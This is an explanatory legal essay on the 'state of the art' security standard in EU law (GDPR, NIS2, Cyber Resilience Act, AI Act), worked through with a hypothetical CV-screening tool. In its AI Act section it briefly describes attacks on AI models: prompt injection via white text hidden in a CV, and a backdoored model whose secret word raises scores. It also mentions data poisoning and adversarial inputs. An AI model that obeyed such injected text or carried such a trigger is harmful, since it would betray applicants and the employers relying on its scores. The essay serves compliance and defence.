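# "State of the art" security duties in EU law and how they apply to AI systems

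## What "state of the art" means and which EU laws require it

"State of the art" is a standard in European Union law for how well organisations must secure data, computer networks and digital products. It refers to the level of protection that effective measures available on the market provide at a given time. This level rises as technology improves, so an organisation whose encryption or login checks met the standard five years ago may fall short today if it still uses the same ones.

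Three EU laws matter most for "state of the art" security duties, and all three use the phrase without defining it. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) covers personal data. The *NIS 2 Directive* (NIS2, 2022) covers the computer systems of organisations in critical and important sectors such as energy. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (CRA, 2024) covers hardware and software that companies supply on the EU market.

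Lawyers used the phrase "state of the art" long before anyone applied it to computer security. In patent law, it means the existing knowledge against which an examiner tests whether an invention is new. In product liability law, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the day could not have revealed the defect. Sandra Schmitz's *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'* distinguishes these older uses from security law, where the phrase describes a goal that an organisation has to work towards.

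Legislators prefer a moving goal to a list of measures because a statute that prescribed one encryption method would be out of date as soon as somebody broke that method, and amending EU legislation takes years. So the laws tend to list the subjects that security measures must cover and leave the required level of security open. NIS2, for instance, requires backup management, supply chain security and policies on cryptography, but does not specify a cipher or backup product.

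The drawback is that nobody can tell from the statute what to buy. Some member states have tried to help with rules that are easier to update. In France, a 2018 decree let ministers set security rules by order. In Germany, operators of critical infrastructure and their industry associations could propose sector standards for the national authority to approve. Schmitz is wary of the German arrangement because an association has an interest in winning approval for whatever its members already regard as best practice, which may well fall below the state of the art.

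### The three Kalkar levels

The most influential attempt to define "state of the art" came in the Kalkar case, a 1978 German dispute over the licensing of a fast-breeder reactor. The Federal Constitutional Court sorted the vague technical terms in German statutes into three levels.

The lowest level is the generally accepted rules of technology, which are measures that have proven themselves in practice and that most experts accept, though they need not be the best available. The concept comes from building law, and German lawyers presume that a technical standard such as a DIN norm reflects these rules unless someone proves otherwise. The state of the art is the next level, and it is judged by the front of technical development rather than by wide acceptance or a long record. The highest level is the state of science and technology, which includes the latest scientific knowledge whether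 or not anybody can yet build or buy a product that uses it. Under this standard, the court held that the authority must refuse a reactor licence if engineers cannot yet achieve the precautions that science shows to be necessary.

A judge can identify a generally accepted rule by establishing what most practitioners think, but to identify the state of the art, the judge has to decide which of several competing measures works best. That requires the judge, in Schmitz's phrase, to "enter into technicians' controversies".

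A measure also moves between levels as it ages. One example is a defence against prompt injection, an attack in which a language model treats text it reads as an instruction and changes its behaviour as a result. While the defence exists only in a research paper, it belongs to the state of science and technology. Once a company sells a working version, it can become part of the state of the art, and if most practitioners adopt it, it joins the generally accepted rules. TeleTrusT, the German IT security association, describes the same life cycle in its guideline. Schmitz writes that a measure enters the state of the art when it reaches market maturity. However, her definition covers only the measures on the market that are most effective at achieving the law's aim, so a product that is on sale but does not work is excluded.

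Schmitz argues that the three levels suit EU security law as well as German nuclear law, because they are abstract enough to apply beyond reactors and they allow for technology becoming outdated. This is persuasive up to a point, but a German court cannot decide what an EU regulation means, and that meaning must be the same in every official language. The wording of GDPR Article 32 also differs between languages. The German version has "Stand der Technik", the Kalkar court's term for its middle level, while the French version has "état des connaissances" (state of knowledge), which sounds closer to the top level.

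The rest of the sentence in Article 32 confirms that "state of the art" belongs at the middle level. It makes the cost of implementation a factor, and it would be odd to weigh the cost of a measure that nobody can yet implement. The Kalkar levels are best treated as a useful guide to the possible meanings, and they happen to place the EU phrase correctly.

### Whether the standard depends on the organisation

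Schmitz calls the standard "purely objective" because the state of the art depends on what the market offers, not on the means of the individual organisation. She bases this on the structure of the provisions, which list cost as a separate factor alongside the state of the art. Listing cost separately would be redundant if the state of the art already included affordability.

Elsewhere in the same chapter, however, she sets the minimum at the best technique available "to the operator in question". Taken literally, this is a different standard, because it would require less of an operator with a smaller budget or fewer contacts.

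The phrase probably comes from environmental law, which she discusses a few pages earlier. The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive requires factories to use "best available techniques", and it defines a technique as available only if it is economically viable for the sector and reasonably accessible to the operator. This makes cost part of the standard, whereas the security laws keep cost separate from it, so the phrase does not fit them.

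Whether the standard is objective or relative to the operator determines when a vendor has to justify its choices. If a vendor with ten employees cannot afford a monitoring tool that its larger competitors use, the tool is still the state of the art on the objective reading, and the vendor has to justify doing without it by weighing the price against the risk. On the relative reading, the tool would never have counted as the state of the art for this vendor, so it would have nothing to justify. Schmitz accepts that high costs can excuse a departure from the state of the art, which makes sense only if the standard does not vary with the operator's means. Her one hard case is a tool that a single supplier offers to competitors on abusive terms and that may therefore not be "available". Even that case depends on market conditions rather than the operator's budget.

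So the objective reading is the better one, and the case for it is stronger now than when she made it. She was writing about the first NIS Directive of 2016, where the concern about financial burdens appeared in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. NIS2 includes the cost of implementation in the binding text.

### What the three laws require

GDPR Article 32 applies to controllers (organisations that decide why and how to process personal data) and processors (organisations that handle the data on a controller's behalf). Both must implement measures that ensure a level of security appropriate to the risk, "taking into account the state of the art", the cost of the measures, and the nature and purposes of the processing. Because they only have to take the state of the art into account, organisations must know and weigh it but may lawfully stay below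 it where the risk is small and the expense is large.

However, an organisation cannot justify weaker security by cost alone. Costs count "in relation to the risks and the nature of the personal data", according to the accompanying recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its page *Article 32*. A sum that would be excessive for protecting a newsletter list may be reasonable for medical files.

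The weighing also continues after processing begins. Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design, requires the controller to consider the state of the art both when choosing the means of processing and during the processing. Article 32 doesn't specify when to consider it, but does require, as appropriate, a process for regularly testing whether the measures work, which has much the same effect.

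NIS2 Article 21(1) also requires organisations to take into account the state of the art, relevant European and international standards "where applicable", and the cost of implementation. In judging proportionality, they must consider their exposure to risk, their size, and the likelihood and severity of incidents, including the effects on society and the economy. GDPR Article 32 does not expressly list size as a factor. Under NIS2, being small does little to reduce the duties of an operator whose failure would black out a region, because the severity of incidents also counts.

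NIS2 is a directive, so member states have to turn it into national law, and Article 5 allows them to demand more than the EU minimum. Germany has used a firmer verb. Under section 30 of its BSI Act, the security measures of covered organisations should comply with the state of the art ("sollen den Stand der Technik einhalten"). In German statutes, "sollen" is binding in the normal case and allows departures only on special grounds. Cost is still a factor under the same section, so the gap between the German and EU wording is smaller than the verbs suggest, but a German company below the state of the art has more to justify.

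The CRA is built differently. Its central duty, in Annex I, is that manufacturers design, develop and produce their products so as to ensure "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". The state of the art does not appear in that sentence. It appears in exactly three places in the whole regulation:

1. Annex I, Part I, point 2(e) requires products to protect the confidentiality of data, "such as by" encrypting it with "state of the art mechanisms". Even here encryption is an example of a suitable means, and the requirement applies where the manufacturer's risk assessment makes it relevant.
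2. Annex VIII concerns notified bodies, the independent organisations that examine certain products before sale. A body that has approved a product type must follow changes in the "generally acknowledged state of the art" which indicate that the type may no longer comply.
3. Recital 55 deals with products that have to follow a widely used interoperability standard even though its security features are no longer state of the art. The manufacturer may then explain why a requirement does not apply, and must deal with the remaining risk in some other way.

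Outside encryption, the state of the art is evidence of what a manufacturer owes under the CRA, but not the legal measure itself. The common claim that the CRA obliges manufacturers to build every product to the state of the art overstates the text. The best evidence for that claim is the rule on notified bodies, under which progress in technology can make an approved product non-compliant. The requirements therefore seem to move with technology to some degree, and a market surveillance authority deciding what is "appropriate" will surely look at what competing products achieve. But the rule addresses those bodies, and most manufacturers may assess their own products without a notified body. The rule's wording also mixes the Kalkar levels, since "generally acknowledged" is the term for the lowest level.

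The CRA is still strict. A product must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, subject only to the risk assessment, and a manufacturer cannot defend a vulnerability by pointing out that its rivals' products share it. Annex I does not list cost as a factor. The relief for small firms concerns paperwork and fees, and under recital 93 it should reduce administrative costs "without affecting the level of cybersecurity protection".

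| | GDPR, Article 32 | NIS2, Article 21 | CRA, Annex I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Controllers and processors | Essential and important entities, mostly medium-sized or larger, in the listed sectors | Manufacturers of products with digital elements, with lesser duties for importers and distributors |
| What the law protects | Personal data | Network and information systems that the entity uses for its operations or services | Hardware and software on the EU market, with the remote processing that belongs to them |
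| Role of cost | A factor beside the state of the art | A factor beside the state of the art and standards | None in the security requirements |
| Date of application | 25 May 2018 | 18 October 2024, through national law | 11 December 2027; reporting duties since 11 September 2026 |
| Maximum fine | €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Essential entities: at least €10 million or 2%; important entities: at least €7 million or 1.4%; the higher figure counts and states may go beyond it | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

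The GDPR figure applies only to breaches of Article 32. If a data protection authority treats the same failure as a breach of the GDPR's basic principles, which include the integrity and confidentiality of data, the maximum fine rises to €20 million or 4%.

### One tool, three companies

An example shows how the laws divide the work. A software vendor sells a tool that screens job applications, and a large energy company installs it on its recruiters' computers. When a CV arrives, the tool sends the text over the internet to a large language model, which a third company, the model host, runs in its own cloud. The model sends back a summary and a score. The contract with the host is the vendor's, and the CVs pass through the vendor's account. (The AI Act, which classifies recruitment tools of this kind as high-risk, adds duties of its own.)

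The GDPR applies to all three companies. The energy company decides why and how to process the CVs, so it is the controller. The vendor is its processor, and the host is a further processor engaged by the vendor. Under Article 28, the energy company may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security. The vendor needs the energy company's authorisation before it engages the host, must pass on the same data protection obligations by contract, and remains fully liable to the energy company if the host fails to meet them. Article 32 also binds the vendor and the host directly. These roles depend on who handles the data. If the energy company had its own account with the host and the vendor never handled the CVs, the vendor would not be a processor.

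NIS2 binds the energy company, which is an "essential entity" at this size. Article 21 covers the systems that an entity uses for its operations, including the recruitment tool, and a compromised program on an office computer can give an attacker a way into other computers. The energy company must also consider the weaknesses of each *direct* supplier, which here means the vendor. The host supplies the vendor, so the energy company will normally have to address the host's weaknesses through the vendor's contract.

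If the host is at least medium-sized, NIS2 probably covers it in its own right as a cloud computing provider. The NIS2 definition of a cloud service includes the administration of computing resources, and a customer who only sends text to a model arguably administers none. Recital 12 of the CRA weakens this objection, because it counts software as a service among the cloud models that NIS2 covers. Selling software does not by itself bring the vendor under NIS2, but maintaining customers' systems for them may.

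The CRA binds the vendor, as manufacturer of the installed program. The energy company is only a user and has no duties under it. Whether the vendor is also responsible for the model in the cloud depends on Article 3, under which a product includes its "remote data processing" on two conditions: the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer designed and developed the software for that processing, or had this done under its own responsibility. The screening tool meets the first condition because it cannot score a CV without the model. But if the host developed the model independently and offers it to everyone, the second condition is not met, and the model is not part of the product.

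A server on which the vendor's own code prepares the CV text for the model would be covered, as would a model that the vendor built for the tool or that another company built on its behalf. The vendor must still account for an independent model, because the vendor's risk assessment has to cover the conditions in which the tool operates, including sending text to an outside service and acting on what comes back.

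This analysis assumes that customers install the tool. In July 2026 the European Commission took the view that software that runs remotely and that users only access is not a CRA product. If the vendor offered the same screening service, using the same model, through a web page, the CRA would no longer apply, and the vendor would have to check whether NIS2 covered it as a cloud provider. But NIS2 generally applies only to medium-sized and larger companies. A vendor with thirty employees that moved its tool to the browser could therefore fall outside both laws, and GDPR Article 32 would be the only one of the three security duties that still applied to it.

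## How the state of the art is determined for a security measure

A vendor has to consult industry guidelines, guidance from public agencies and formal standards to find out whether its login checks are state of the art. These sources differ considerably in legal weight. If a breach occurs, a regulator or a court decides whether the vendor drew the right conclusions from them.

### TeleTrusT's scoring method

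TeleTrusT's guideline rates each security measure separately. The association set up a task force for this in 2015, when Germany's IT Security Act began requiring operators of critical infrastructure to meet the state of the art. The first edition followed in 2016. More than 40 people in Germany and Austria take part, according to *TeleTrusT Handreichung Stand der Technik zur Umsetzung zukunftsfähiger Sicherheitskonzepte* (2025), a set of slides from UNINET, an Austrian consultancy with staff on the task force.

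The English version of TeleTrusT (2023) sets out the procedure. An author describes a measure in a standard template, and IT security experts rate it anonymously on an online platform. The task force's evaluation panel then discusses the ratings, agrees on a result, and checks that the text is correct and up to date. If the panel rejects a contribution, it gives its reasons to the author, who can revise and resubmit the text.

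The template contains questions about how widely experts recognise the measure and how far it has been proven in practice. Each question has three possible answers, one for each Kalkar level, and the rater must justify the answer chosen. Each answer is worth a number of points, and the average scores for the two subjects determine the measure's position on a chart.

This chart shows proof in practice from left to right and recognition by experts from bottom to top. Measures that have not yet reached the market are on the left, at the state of science and technology, however highly experts regard them. The state of the art begins at market entry. Measures that are both well proven and widely recognised are in the upper right, at the generally accepted rules of technology. Measures that experts hardly recognise or no longer recognise are at the bottom. TeleTrusT considers market entry easy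 to identify, but finds it hard to separate the state of the art from the generally accepted rules.

Neither average shows how well a measure works. TeleTrusT defines the state of the art as the best performance available on the market, but it assumes that each measure suits its purpose and does not test competing measures against each other. A good position on the chart therefore shows that a measure is mature and respected, but does not show that it is the most effective one available.

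Under the TeleTrusT guideline, a company must itself regularly compare its security measures with the alternatives on the market, using a transparent method, to prove that it follows the state of the art. Installing patches is not enough. The guideline leaves out cost because only the individual organisation can weigh a price against its own need for protection.

### Multi-factor authentication as an example

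Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires users to prove their identity in at least two ways, such as a password and a one-time code. It protects against stolen or guessed passwords. TeleTrusT attributes 81% of all data breaches to such passwords, citing a 2017 report by the telecoms company Verizon. The threat is real, but TeleTrusT overstates the finding, since Verizon's figure covered only breaches that involved hacking.

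MFA does well on both recognition and use in practice. TeleTrusT lists several bodies and laws that it reads as requiring MFA for sensitive systems, including the US standards institute NIST, the EU's payment services directive and the German financial regulator. Many applications also have MFA built in already. That rules out the state of science and technology and leaves the other two levels. UNINET shows MFA as state of the art, along with software that detects attacks on individual computers. By contrast, it gives an example, marked as constructed, in which post-quantum cryptography (encryption meant to withstand quantum computers) does not yet count as state of the art.

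The result is a little surprising, because a measure that regulators demand and ordinary software includes should be close to the generally accepted rules. One explanation is that "multi-factor authentication" (MFA) covers methods of very different strength. TeleTrusT warns that the methods are not all equivalent and advises against combining two from the same category, such as a password and a PIN.

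A user can be tricked into typing a one-time code into a fake login page, but a security key that checks the website's address will not respond to the fake page. The Bavarian state office for IT security (LSI) has published a guide to this stronger kind of MFA for public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, *Phishing-resistente Multifaktor-Authentifizierung* (2025). A company that introduced text-message codes in 2018 therefore cannot assume that a favourable rating for MFA applies to those codes.

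### From research to obsolescence

The chart also shows a measure's life cycle from research to market to common practice. TeleTrusT (2018), the German edition, included only these three stages. By 2023, TeleTrusT had added a fourth, in which a measure loses experts' recognition and organisations can no longer use it. This happens when attackers have defeated the measure or its manufacturer stops supporting it.

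The fourth stage fills a gap in the Kalkar scheme, which has no level for a measure that is still widespread and on sale but no longer effective. One example is MD5, a hash function that turns a password into a scrambled value so that a system can store that value instead of the password. Researchers demonstrated serious weaknesses in MD5 in 2004, and modern computers can test password guesses against MD5 values very quickly, but older systems kept using it for many years.

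The guideline is less clear about when a new measure becomes state of the art. In one passage, TeleTrusT treats a measure as state of the art as soon as it is launched. In another, it requires state-of-the-art products to have been tested successfully in practice, which a newly launched product has not been. The stricter version fits the definition better, because nobody can yet show that an untried product is the most effective one available. The difference matters most for young technologies, including defences for AI models.

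### What the 2025 edition changed

TeleTrusT published a revised German edition of its guideline in June 2025. *Recalibrating IT security* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Clyde & Co, says the new edition's subjects include zero trust architecture (in which a network trusts no user or device by default), tools for securing cloud systems, crisis management and supplier risk. It also lists confidential computing and web application firewalls as part of a shift towards newer technology, although the 2023 edition already had entries on confidential computing and on protecting web applications. CyberCompare's *Marktkommentar #33*, a newsletter from a TeleTrusT member firm, reports that the guideline still classifies each measure by expert recognition and proof in practice.

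The new edition covers AI. Clyde & Co mentions safeguards against prompt injection and against model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model or its training data. The edition refers readers to a list of common AI security risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit.

However, a safeguard can appear in the guideline without a rating. Two months before publication, UNINET listed the effects of AI on information security as a planned "excursus", separate from the new measures. The only excursus in the 2023 edition, on ransomware, was in an appendix outside the rated entries. A vendor should therefore not assume that prompt injection filters are state of the art just because they appear in the guideline.

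### Sector standards and ENISA's guidance

Public authorities also help define "state of the art". Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) approves the country's sector standards, and its draft guide to writing them set out four steps: defining the scope and protection goals, assessing the threats to the sector, analysing the risks, and deriving suitable measures. The first approved standard, for water and sanitation, dates from August 2017.

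BSI approval gives such a standard more authority than an association could give it alone. But TeleTrusT complains that nobody outside the process can tell how the water sector chose its measures or by what criteria the BSI accepted them as state of the art. Even with an approved standard, the exact minimum each operator must meet still depends on its situation.

ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, supported the TeleTrusT guideline but did not issue it as an official EU interpretation of "state of the art". ENISA's announcement, *What is "state of the art" in IT security?*, names TeleTrusT as the guideline's writer and describes the English version as published "in cooperation with" ENISA. The agency's director at the time also spoke of "contributing to this handbook".

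In June 2025, ENISA published its own guidance on the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), which spells out the NIS2 security measures for digital infrastructure and certain digital services, such as cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces and search engines. In the recruitment example, the regulation would bind the model host if it counts as a cloud provider, but not the energy company. The regulation is binding, but ENISA describes its guidance as not legally binding and tells companies to consult their national authorities first.

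MFA again shows how a legal duty becomes something an auditor can check. NIS2 Article 21 lists MFA among the required measures "where appropriate", which alone gives an auditor little to check against. The annex to the implementing regulation requires the strength of the login to match the system's asset classification, which reflects how sensitive the system is. In the recitals, the Commission singles out remote access, sensitive information and administrator accounts. A provider that considers a requirement inappropriate, inapplicable or infeasible should document its reasons.

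ENISA's guidance adds practical advice and examples of evidence to the requirements. For MFA, an auditor could ask for the provider's list of classified assets, the login settings of the systems on that list, and the written reasons for any exceptions. If an administrator can reach a sensitive system with only a password and the provider has no written reason for it, the auditor has found a specific failure.

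The regulation makes some allowance for size. For instance, very small providers that struggle to give conflicting tasks to different people may compensate with closer management oversight or more logging. Following the annex does not guarantee that a provider's measures are state of the art, because the Commission based it on international standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, and standards tend to record practice that is already well established.

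In January 2026 the Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act and targeted amendments to NIS2. The package would add to this route rather than replace it. It would create a European certificate for an organisation's overall security, which could serve as evidence of compliance with NIS2. This might spare a company from proving the same facts to several authorities, but someone would still have to decide which measures the certificate should require and how often to update them.

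### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

For products under the CRA, a company can follow a harmonised standard, which has a stronger legal effect than guidance. The European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request, and each covers some of the CRA's requirements. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity. Authorities must then assume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

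Manufacturers may meet the requirements in another way, but without the presumption they must demonstrate that their solution is good enough. For some products, the choice also affects who carries out the assessment. The CRA classes password managers as important products, for example, so their makers may assess them without an outside body only if they have applied harmonised standards or one of the few recognised alternatives.

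The presumption of conformity covers only what the harmonised standard covers. A standard is written for a typical product, while the CRA requires each manufacturer to assess the risks of its own product in the conditions in which people will use it. The Commission's guidance on the CRA therefore still requires a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard to carry out a risk assessment and address any risks the standard leaves out.

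Suppose that a standard covered the recruitment tool's logins, updates and stored data but not the transfer of CVs to an outside language model. The vendor could rely on the presumption for the first three and would have to justify its handling of the transfer separately. (Standards written for AI systems have their own place under the AI Act.)

The GDPR has no equivalent of harmonised standards. Under Article 32(3), a company may use an approved code of conduct or certification as one element in demonstrating compliance, but neither creates a presumption that its security was adequate.

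### How courts and regulators judge security after a breach

The leading judgment on Article 32 concerns Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency. In 2019 hackers broke into its systems, and data on more than six million people appeared online. One of those people sued for about €510 in compensation for the fear that someone might misuse the data. The Bulgarian Supreme Administrative Court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in December 2023 (C-340/21, *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*).

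The Court held that Article 32 does not require organisations to prevent every breach, and that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security measures were inadequate. The national court must first identify the risks that the processing created, including their likelihood and severity, and then assess whether the measures were appropriate to those risks, given the factors listed in Article 32. It must examine what the measures were and how the organisation applied them, so a well-written security policy is not enough.

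In a claim for damages, the controller must prove that its security measures were appropriate, and the person whose data leaked does not have to prove otherwise. This makes sense, since only the controller knows how it configured its systems. Records of past comparisons and decisions are therefore valuable evidence. For example, a company that considered a stronger login in 2024 and recorded why it rejected it can show the court those reasons.

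The Court also held that a court-appointed expert's report is neither always necessary nor always sufficient. If such a report cannot settle the question automatically, a favourable rating in an industry guideline surely cannot either.

A data protection authority can impose a fine only for an intentional or negligent breach. Published guidance makes negligence easier to establish, since a company can hardly claim not to have known about a weakness that specialists have warned about for years.

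Two decisions by the CNIL, France's data protection authority, illustrate this. In November 2022 it fined the electricity company EDF €600,000 for several breaches, including the use of MD5 to protect the passwords of more than 25,000 customer accounts. In December 2025 it fined Nexpublica, which supplied software to French social services, including offices for disabled people, €1.7 million under Article 32 after users of an online portal were able to see other people's documents. The CNIL attributed most of the weaknesses to a poor grasp of the state of the art and of basic security principles. Audit reports had already identified the weaknesses, but Nexpublica fixed them only after the breach.

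### Whether the industry can define its own standard

Industry bodies may present their own practice as the state of the art, and Schmitz feared that this would make Germany's sector standards too lax. Most of the contributors listed in TeleTrusT's *Task Force "State of the art (in IT security)"* have the opposite incentive, because they are security vendors, consultancies and testing firms, which profit when customers believe that the law requires more of what they sell.

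The 2023 edition, for example, has an entry on software that detects attacks on individual computers, and two of the edition's contributors came from CrowdStrike, a leading seller of such software. This does not show that they wrote the entry or that it is wrong. But CyberCompare finds that some of the guideline's recommendations go far beyond what cyber insurers usually demand, and praises the guideline for helping to justify security budgets. TeleTrusT also has a commercial interest in the phrase itself. Its annual report, *Bericht des Vorstands* (2025), lists "Stand der Technik" in IT security among the association's registered trademarks.

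Anonymous rating and public discussion of the drafts provide some protection against bias. More importantly, the guideline does not bind any court. TeleTrusT describes it as a starting point that does not replace legal or technical advice on the individual case. Under C-340/21, a court must examine for itself whether the measures suited the risks.

That reply is legally correct but understates the guideline's practical influence. Clyde & Co expect authorities and courts to rely on the guideline when they assess security under Article 32. Since the controller bears the burden of proof in a damages claim, a company that left out a recommended measure will probably have to explain why. It can still succeed if it shows that a cheaper measure dealt with the risk. A company that adopted every recommended measure can also lose if it configured them badly. The guideline is good evidence of which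 measures are available on the market, but much weaker evidence of which ones a particular company needs.

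## How the AI Act's security duties fit with the other three laws

The AI Act has its own security rules for high-risk AI systems such as the recruitment tool. The vendor is the "provider", the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, and has most of the duties. The energy company is the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. The main rules are in Article 15 and will apply to recruitment tools from 2 December 2027.

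### What Article 15 requires

A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. A provider that breaches these requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

Accuracy is how often the system gets the answer right. In the instructions for use, the provider must state the relevant metrics and the levels the system achieves. For the screening tool, one metric might be the share of qualified applicants it wrongly ranks near the bottom.

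Robustness means that the system must be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside the system or in its surroundings. Providers can achieve this through backups or fail-safe plans, for instance. If the system keeps learning after sale, the provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs return as inputs. For example, a screening tool that learns from recruiters' decisions has this problem if its scores influenced those decisions.

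Cybersecurity is about attackers. Under paragraph 5, the system must withstand unauthorised third parties who exploit its vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. The paragraph, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* reproduces in full, also names the AI-specific problems that a provider's measures must address "where appropriate":

| Problem | What the attacker does | Example in the screening tool |
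|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulates the training data | Plants false career records so that the model learns to favour one university |
| Model poisoning | Tampers with a pre-trained component that the developer uses in training | Publishes a language model in which a secret word raises any CV's score |
| Adversarial examples (model evasion) | Designs an input that makes the model err | Words a CV so that the model misjudges the applicant's experience |
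| Confidentiality attacks | Extracts information about the training data or the model | Queries the tool until its answers reveal whether a certain person's CV was in the training data |
| Model flaws | Exploits a weakness in the model itself | Discovers that very long CVs always score well |

The Act does not define "model flaws", which seems to be a catch-all. It also does not mention prompt injection, as when a job applicant hides an instruction to the model in white text in a CV. Prompt injection is arguably a kind of adversarial example, but the general duty in paragraph 5 covers it either way, because the applicant is authorised to submit a CV but not to change how the tool scores it.

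Paragraph 5 requires measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks. Providers should also consider the ordinary security of the underlying computer infrastructure where appropriate, according to Recital 76 (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

The AI Act treats resistance to adversarial examples as part of cybersecurity, whereas machine-learning research treats it as a form of robustness. This matters legally because compliance with the CRA can count as compliance with the Act's cybersecurity requirements but not with its robustness requirements. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in the provisions on both subjects and try to connect the legal terms with the technical ones.

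### Whether "appropriate" is weaker than "state of the art"

Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, criticizes the AI Act for requiring "appropriate" cybersecurity, which he considers a weaker standard than the state of the art. He calls the choice surprising because it does not align with the CRA or NIS2.

The GDPR, NIS2 and the CRA all require an "appropriate" level of security, as Article 15 of the AI Act does, so the comparison with the CRA fails. Unlike the GDPR and NIS2, Article 15 does not name the state of the art as a factor.

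Article 8(1) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to meet all the requirements of its section, including Article 15, taking into account their purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art on AI and AI-related technologies" (Springlex, *Article 8 Compliance with the requirements*, 2024). Together, Articles 8 and 15 have much the same form as GDPR Article 32, but they are stricter in one respect because neither lists cost as a factor.

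However, the words "generally acknowledged" lower the standard, as they do in the CRA's rule on notified bodies. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a paper on standards for the AI Act, defines state-of-the-art practices as those widely accepted as good at a given time. That is close to the lowest Kalkar level, the generally accepted rules of technology. On this reading, a defence that has proven effective in tests but has few users could be state of the art under the GDPR but not under the AI Act. Many defences for AI models are new, so "generally acknowledged" may weaken the duty more than "appropriate" does.

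The Act also contains a firmer duty, which gives Ludvigsen some support. Providers may exceptionally process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. Article 4a, which replaced an older provision in July 2026, allows this only if the data are subject to "state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures". These measures are a condition of the processing, and the wording is not qualified by "taking into account" or "generally acknowledged". The legislators evidently could have written an equally strict duty for the security of the system as a whole, but chose a softer one.

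### When compliance with the CRA is enough

Article 12 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act spares vendors from having to prove the same security twice. It applies to products that fall under the CRA and are also high-risk AI systems, and it sets three conditions:

1. The product meets the security requirements in Part I of Annex I.
2. The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet Part II of the same annex.
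3. The EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product's compliance with the CRA, demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

If the product meets all three, the law treats it as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The vendor must still show that the system is accurate and robust.

Under the third condition, a vendor cannot secure the tool's logins and updates, ignore data poisoning, and then rely on the CRA, because the declaration would not demonstrate what Article 15 requires. The European Commission's *Recital 77* page, which reproduces part of the AI Act's preamble, confirms that the CRA risk assessment for a high-risk system should consider attempts to alter the system's behaviour, including AI-specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks, and, where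 relevant, risks to fundamental rights. A recital is not binding by itself, but this one explains a binding condition. The vendor can put all this into one document, since the CRA allows its risk assessment to form part of the one that the AI Act requires.

The recruitment tool shows why the third condition is needed. If the host developed the language model independently, the model is not part of the vendor's product under the CRA. But it is part of the AI system that scores the applicants, so Article 15 covers its effect on those scores. The vendor could meet every requirement of Annex I for the installed program without addressing whether the model resists manipulation. The third condition requires the vendor to address the model too.

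Under Article 25(4) of the AI Act, the vendor and the host must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the vendor needs from the host to comply, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. Breaches of this duty have been on the Act's list of finable infringements since July 2026.

### Who checks the product

CRA Article 12 also determines which conformity assessment a product must pass before sale. In general, the AI Act's procedure covers both laws. For recruitment tools, that procedure is internal control, which means the provider does the assessment itself. Where the AI Act requires a notified body, that body may also check the CRA requirements if it meets the CRA's conditions for such bodies.

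Products that the CRA classes as important or critical are an exception. Suppose a company sells network management software, which is an important product, and the software has an AI component that is high-risk because it serves as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. The AI Act would let the company assess the software itself. Under the exception, the CRA's procedure applies to the CRA's security requirements, so the company may need an outside body to check that the software meets them. Without this exception, a manufacturer could avoid an outside security check by adding a high-risk AI function to its product.

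Manufacturers covered by Article 12 may also test their products in the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled trials under an authority's supervision. Each member state must have a sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027.

### High-risk systems outside the CRA

Ludvigsen considers it less important that most of Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, because other EU cybersecurity laws already cover those systems, but they do not cover all of them. The browser version of the screening tool is not a CRA product in the Commission's view, but it is still a high-risk AI system. AI in medical devices is in a similar position, since the CRA excludes those devices and leaves their security to medical device law.

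In these cases the provider cannot rely on CRA Article 12 and must demonstrate compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act directly. It can follow a harmonised standard for the AI Act, once one exists, or obtain a certificate under a European cybersecurity scheme. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 42*, such a certificate creates a presumption of conformity with the cybersecurity requirements it covers. If the provider does neither, it has to justify its own measures.

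Article 15 therefore imposes some of the security duties that the vendor with thirty employees would otherwise avoid, having moved its tool to the browser and fallen outside both the CRA and NIS2. It adds protection of the scores against manipulation to the protection that GDPR Article 32 gives the applicants' data.

### Why robustness lacks a usable test

A provider must show robustness separately, whichever route it takes for cybersecurity. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the Act does not specify how. Article 15 contains no metrics or thresholds and leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

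They explain that a system's robustness depends on how the tester defines it. The tester first has to decide which aspect of performance should stay stable, and then which disturbances the system should withstand. Both decisions depend on the use, the data and the type of model. For the screening tool, the ranking of applicants should presumably stay the same when a CV has an unusual layout or a few spelling mistakes, which a test with blurred images would not measure.

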